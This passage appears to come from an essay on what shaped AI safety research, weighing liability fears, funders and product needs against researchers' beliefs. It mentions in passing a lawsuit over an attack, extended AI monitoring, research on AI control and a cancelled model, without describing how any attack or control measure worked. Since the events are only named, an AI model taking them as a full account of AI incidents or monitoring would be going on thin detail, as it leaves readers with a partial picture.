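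People in the field have long feared lawsuits. O'Keefe and O'Leary wrote in 1993 that concern over liability had hindered the introduction of medical and tax expert systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had already extended its monitoring by then, so the suit did not cause that change, though the company may well have expected a lawsuit.

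Funders can create a field without changing what many researchers believe. NASA paid for the workshops and DARPA paid for explainable AI, so researchers who wanted the money had a reason to call their work verification or explanation. But where Open Philanthropy paid for research on catastrophic risks, its own beliefs about control may have shaped the work even if the researchers were not especially worried.

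Product needs explain the most about how safety work developed. Lydiard attributed the interest in verification to the move from small prototypes to real applications, many of them inside larger systems. Stachowitz and colleagues likewise began by citing industry's and government's growing reliance on expert systems. Customers want reliable answers, whatever a system's developers think about losing control. The same need explains why companies quickly adopted learning from human preferences, while research on safe exploration or side effects did not become standard in chatbots. Beliefs may better explain who began a line of work and which problem they chose. In 2017, researchers studying learning from human preferences asked people to compare clips of a simulated robot, when a company that only wanted a better product had easier ways to get one.

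The best evidence that beliefs influenced safety work comes from decisions that were bad for the product. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is one example, but the company was under intense public scrutiny at the time, which may also have influenced the decision. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s rejected their most accurate model without such pressure.
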